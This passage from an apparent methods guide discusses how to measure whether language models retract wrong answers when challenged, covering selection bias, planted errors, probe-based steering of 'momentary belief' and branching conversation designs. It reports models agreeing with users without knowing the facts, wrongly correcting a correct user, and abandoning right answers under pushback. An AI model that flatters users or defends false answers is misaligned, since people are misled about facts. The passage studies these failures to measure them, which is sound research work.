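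A model can also double down on a false version of events when the user was right from the start. *It's Not a Lie If You Believe It*, a blog post from July 2026, gives an example from *Seinfeld*. In one episode, Jerry takes a lie-detector test about whether he watches a soap opera. The author recalled this correctly in a hastily typed question, but Claude Opus 4.8 replied that the character was George. When the same message was sent 30 times through the API, Opus 4.8 wrongly corrected the user 19 times (63%). Opus 5, released just before the post, did so twice (7%).

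For that message, the improvement is too large to be chance. But it is one author's result on one question, which the author found because Opus 4.8 had failed it, and that biases the comparison in favour of any other model. After the author fixed the typos and added the system prompt from Claude's website, the rates were 17% and 10%, a gap that chance could easily explain. When asked directly who took the test, Opus 5 did somewhat worse, with 7 errors in 90 replies against 1 in 180. The author had registered a plan before collecting data, but switched to testing the original message because the planned prompts rarely reproduced the error.

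The study's most useful method is to ask each question in three ways: with no premise, with the true premise and with the tempting false one. Claude Sonnet 4.6's results show why all three matter. In 36 attempts at the original message, in which the user was right, the model never contradicted the user, but it answered wrongly all 36 times when asked the question with no premise. It had evidently been agreeing with the user without knowing the fact, and might have agreed just as readily with a false version.

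### Each model is challenged on its own mistakes

Researchers can ask every model the same first questions, but to study retraction they can challenge each model only on the questions it got wrong. Suppose models C and D both retract 80% of their easy errors, which a brief check would catch, and 30% of their hard ones. D is more accurate than C and makes fewer easy errors.

| | Easy errors withdrawn | Hard errors withdrawn | All errors withdrawn |
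|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 16 of 20 (80%) | 9 of 30 (30%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| Model D | 4 of 5 (80%) | 9 of 30 (30%) | 13 of 35 (37%) |

D appears 13 points worse at retracting, although the two models respond identically to errors of equal difficulty. The same selection probably affects right answers. A stronger model's right answers include some on hard questions, where it was less sure. Lee found that a model's confidence in its first answer strongly predicted whether it would abandon that answer. Both effects lower the stronger model's discrimination.

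The direction of the bias sometimes strengthens a conclusion. In the study by Nikeghbal and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B was eligible for a challenge on 59% of the questions and GPT-5.1 on 89%. Llama was therefore challenged mostly on easier questions, and it still retracted nearly all of the challenged answers.

**Shared errors.** The researcher can compare the models only on questions that all of them got wrong and, separately, on questions that all of them got right. This restores the advantage of a crossed design, but the set of qualifying questions shrinks quickly as models are added. Only 11 of Dasu and colleagues' 270 impossible requests fooled all 17 of their models. Questions that every model gets wrong are also unusually hard, and the models may have given different wrong answers to them, some easier to defend than others. The researcher should select questions using one set of replies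 and challenge a different set, as when sorting questions by what each model knows.

**Planted errors.** The researcher can give every model the same conversation history, in which the first answer is false, and then challenge that answer. The researcher can also do this with correct answers. This method gives the cleanest comparison of the three because every model is challenged on the same question and answer, but it shows how models handle their own errors only if they treat planted errors the same way.

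A researcher can adjust for difficulty by using models outside the comparison to estimate how hard each question is, then either comparing withdrawal rates at each level of difficulty or giving the levels equal weight. Equal weighting would put both C and D at 55%. This method keeps each model's real errors, but D's withdrawal rate for errors on easy questions is based on only five cases. The method also assumes that an answer is as hard to check as it is to produce, which may not be true. For example, someone may struggle to name a politician born in New York but know at once that Hillary Clinton was born elsewhere.

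### Momentary belief and planted errors

In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) asked models to name, for example, a politician born in New York City, and kept only the wrong answers that the model could recognise as wrong. One such answer was "Hillary Clinton" from a model that gave a different birthplace for her when asked separately. They then put the wrong answer back into the model's reply and let the model continue writing, with no challenge from the user.

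The three smaller models rarely retracted their wrong answers. On birthplaces, Llama 3.1 8B retracted 26% of them, OLMo-2 7B 13% and Qwen2.5-7B 11%. When asked to name a child of a celebrity's parent, they retracted 15%, 1.5% and 3%. The larger Llama 3.1 70B retracted 53% on birthplaces. Yang and Jia left out reasoning models, which often reverse themselves before they reach an answer, so these rates don't describe most current assistants.

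Yang and Jia trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to find out why a model stands by an answer it could recognise as wrong. The probe learned to tell right answers from wrong ones on unrelated questions. When applied just after the model's own answer, it predicted poorly whether the answer was true, but much better whether the model would retract it. Yang and Jia interpret this signal as the model's momentary belief, which can differ from the answer the same model gives when asked separately. They then altered the signal directly. The rates for right answers below are calculated from their published figures for Llama 3.1 8B on birthplaces.

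| | Wrong answers retracted | Right answers retracted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 26% | 3% | 0.23 |
| Pushed towards "this is wrong" | 93% | 87% | 0.06 |
| Pushed towards "this is right" | 1% | 0% | 0.01 |
| After training on labelled answers | 85% | 24% | 0.61 |

Pushing the signal changed how often the model retracted, which is good evidence that the signal causes retraction. But it made the model retract right answers almost as often as wrong ones. This version would rank best of the four by retraction rate alone, but its discrimination between right and wrong answers is close to zero. Training the model on answers labelled right or wrong raised both retraction rate and discrimination.

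These results suggest why a shared history can favour a model that would never have made the error in it. If retraction depends on momentary belief, such a model is more likely to recognise a planted "Hillary Clinton" as wrong and withdraw it. Its high retraction rate would show that it can spot another model's error, not that it would admit its own. Yang and Jia did not test this, since they gave each model only its own wrong answers. A researcher could test it by having each model continue the others' histories as well as its own, and reporting the two rates separately.

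Attribution may also affect how models respond. Nikeghbal and colleagues repeated their challenges with a note telling the model that it had written the argument in an earlier session. The flip rate rose for all seven models, by 7 points on average, but by 19 for Qwen3.5-4B and less than 1 for Llama 3.1 8B. If models also differ in how much extra weight they give a planted answer because it seems to be their own, that will account for some of the gap between them.

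The form of the question can change the result as much as the choice of model. Llama 3.1 8B retracted 46% of its errors when the request began "Can you name", but 6% when it ended with "Just name one." One likely reason is that a model that stops after the name never writes the sentence in which it would retract the answer. In the original format, Llama stopped immediately 74% of the time. When Yang and Jia added the word "is" after the name to keep it writing, its retraction rate on birthplaces rose from 26% to 57%. A family that tends to give short answers may have a lower retraction rate because its replies leave less room for a retraction, as with Lee's limits on reply length.

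### Branching from one first answer

If a researcher asks "Are you sure?" and then insists in the same conversation that the model is wrong, the first challenge also affects the second result. *Branching* avoids this carryover. The researcher records the question and the model's first answer, copies both into several fresh sessions, and adds a different challenge to each, so every challenge follows the same answer.

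Saadat and Nemzer used this design. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started with 131 right answers and lost 9 of them under "Are you sure?" and 93 under "You are wrong!" The difficulty of the questions and the quality of the first answers can't explain the difference, because both were identical under the two challenges. Branching doesn't solve the selection problem between models, however, because Claude's 131 right answers are a different set from GPT-5.2's 133.

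Their third branch asked for a confidence rating from 1 to 100, which was added to the score if the answer was right and subtracted if it was wrong. Gemini 3 Pro came first with 13,795 points. With 169 right and 31 wrong answers, it would have earned 13,800 by claiming 100% confidence every time. It handled both challenges better than the other models, but its score gives no sign that it was less confident when it was wrong, so asking for confidence ratings can't replace challenging a model.

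A more useful extra branch is a control in which the user only asks the model to state its answer again. Some answers will change even then, and the researcher needs that rate to know how many changes the challenge caused. In the worked example, each of a model's 60 right answers would go into four sessions: the control, the neutral question, the denial and the argument for a falsehood. Each of its 40 wrong answers would go into those four and a fifth with correct evidence, for a total of 440 follow-up replies per model. Running every branch several times would show which answers change only on some runs.

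The copy has to include everything the model had in context when it answered. If a model reasoned before answering and the developer's API doesn't let the researcher pass that reasoning back, the model in each branch has to defend its answer without the reasoning that led to it. Models that depend more on this reasoning could then look less steady than they are in ordinary use. The researcher can check for this by challenging some answers in their original conversations and comparing the results with those from the copies.
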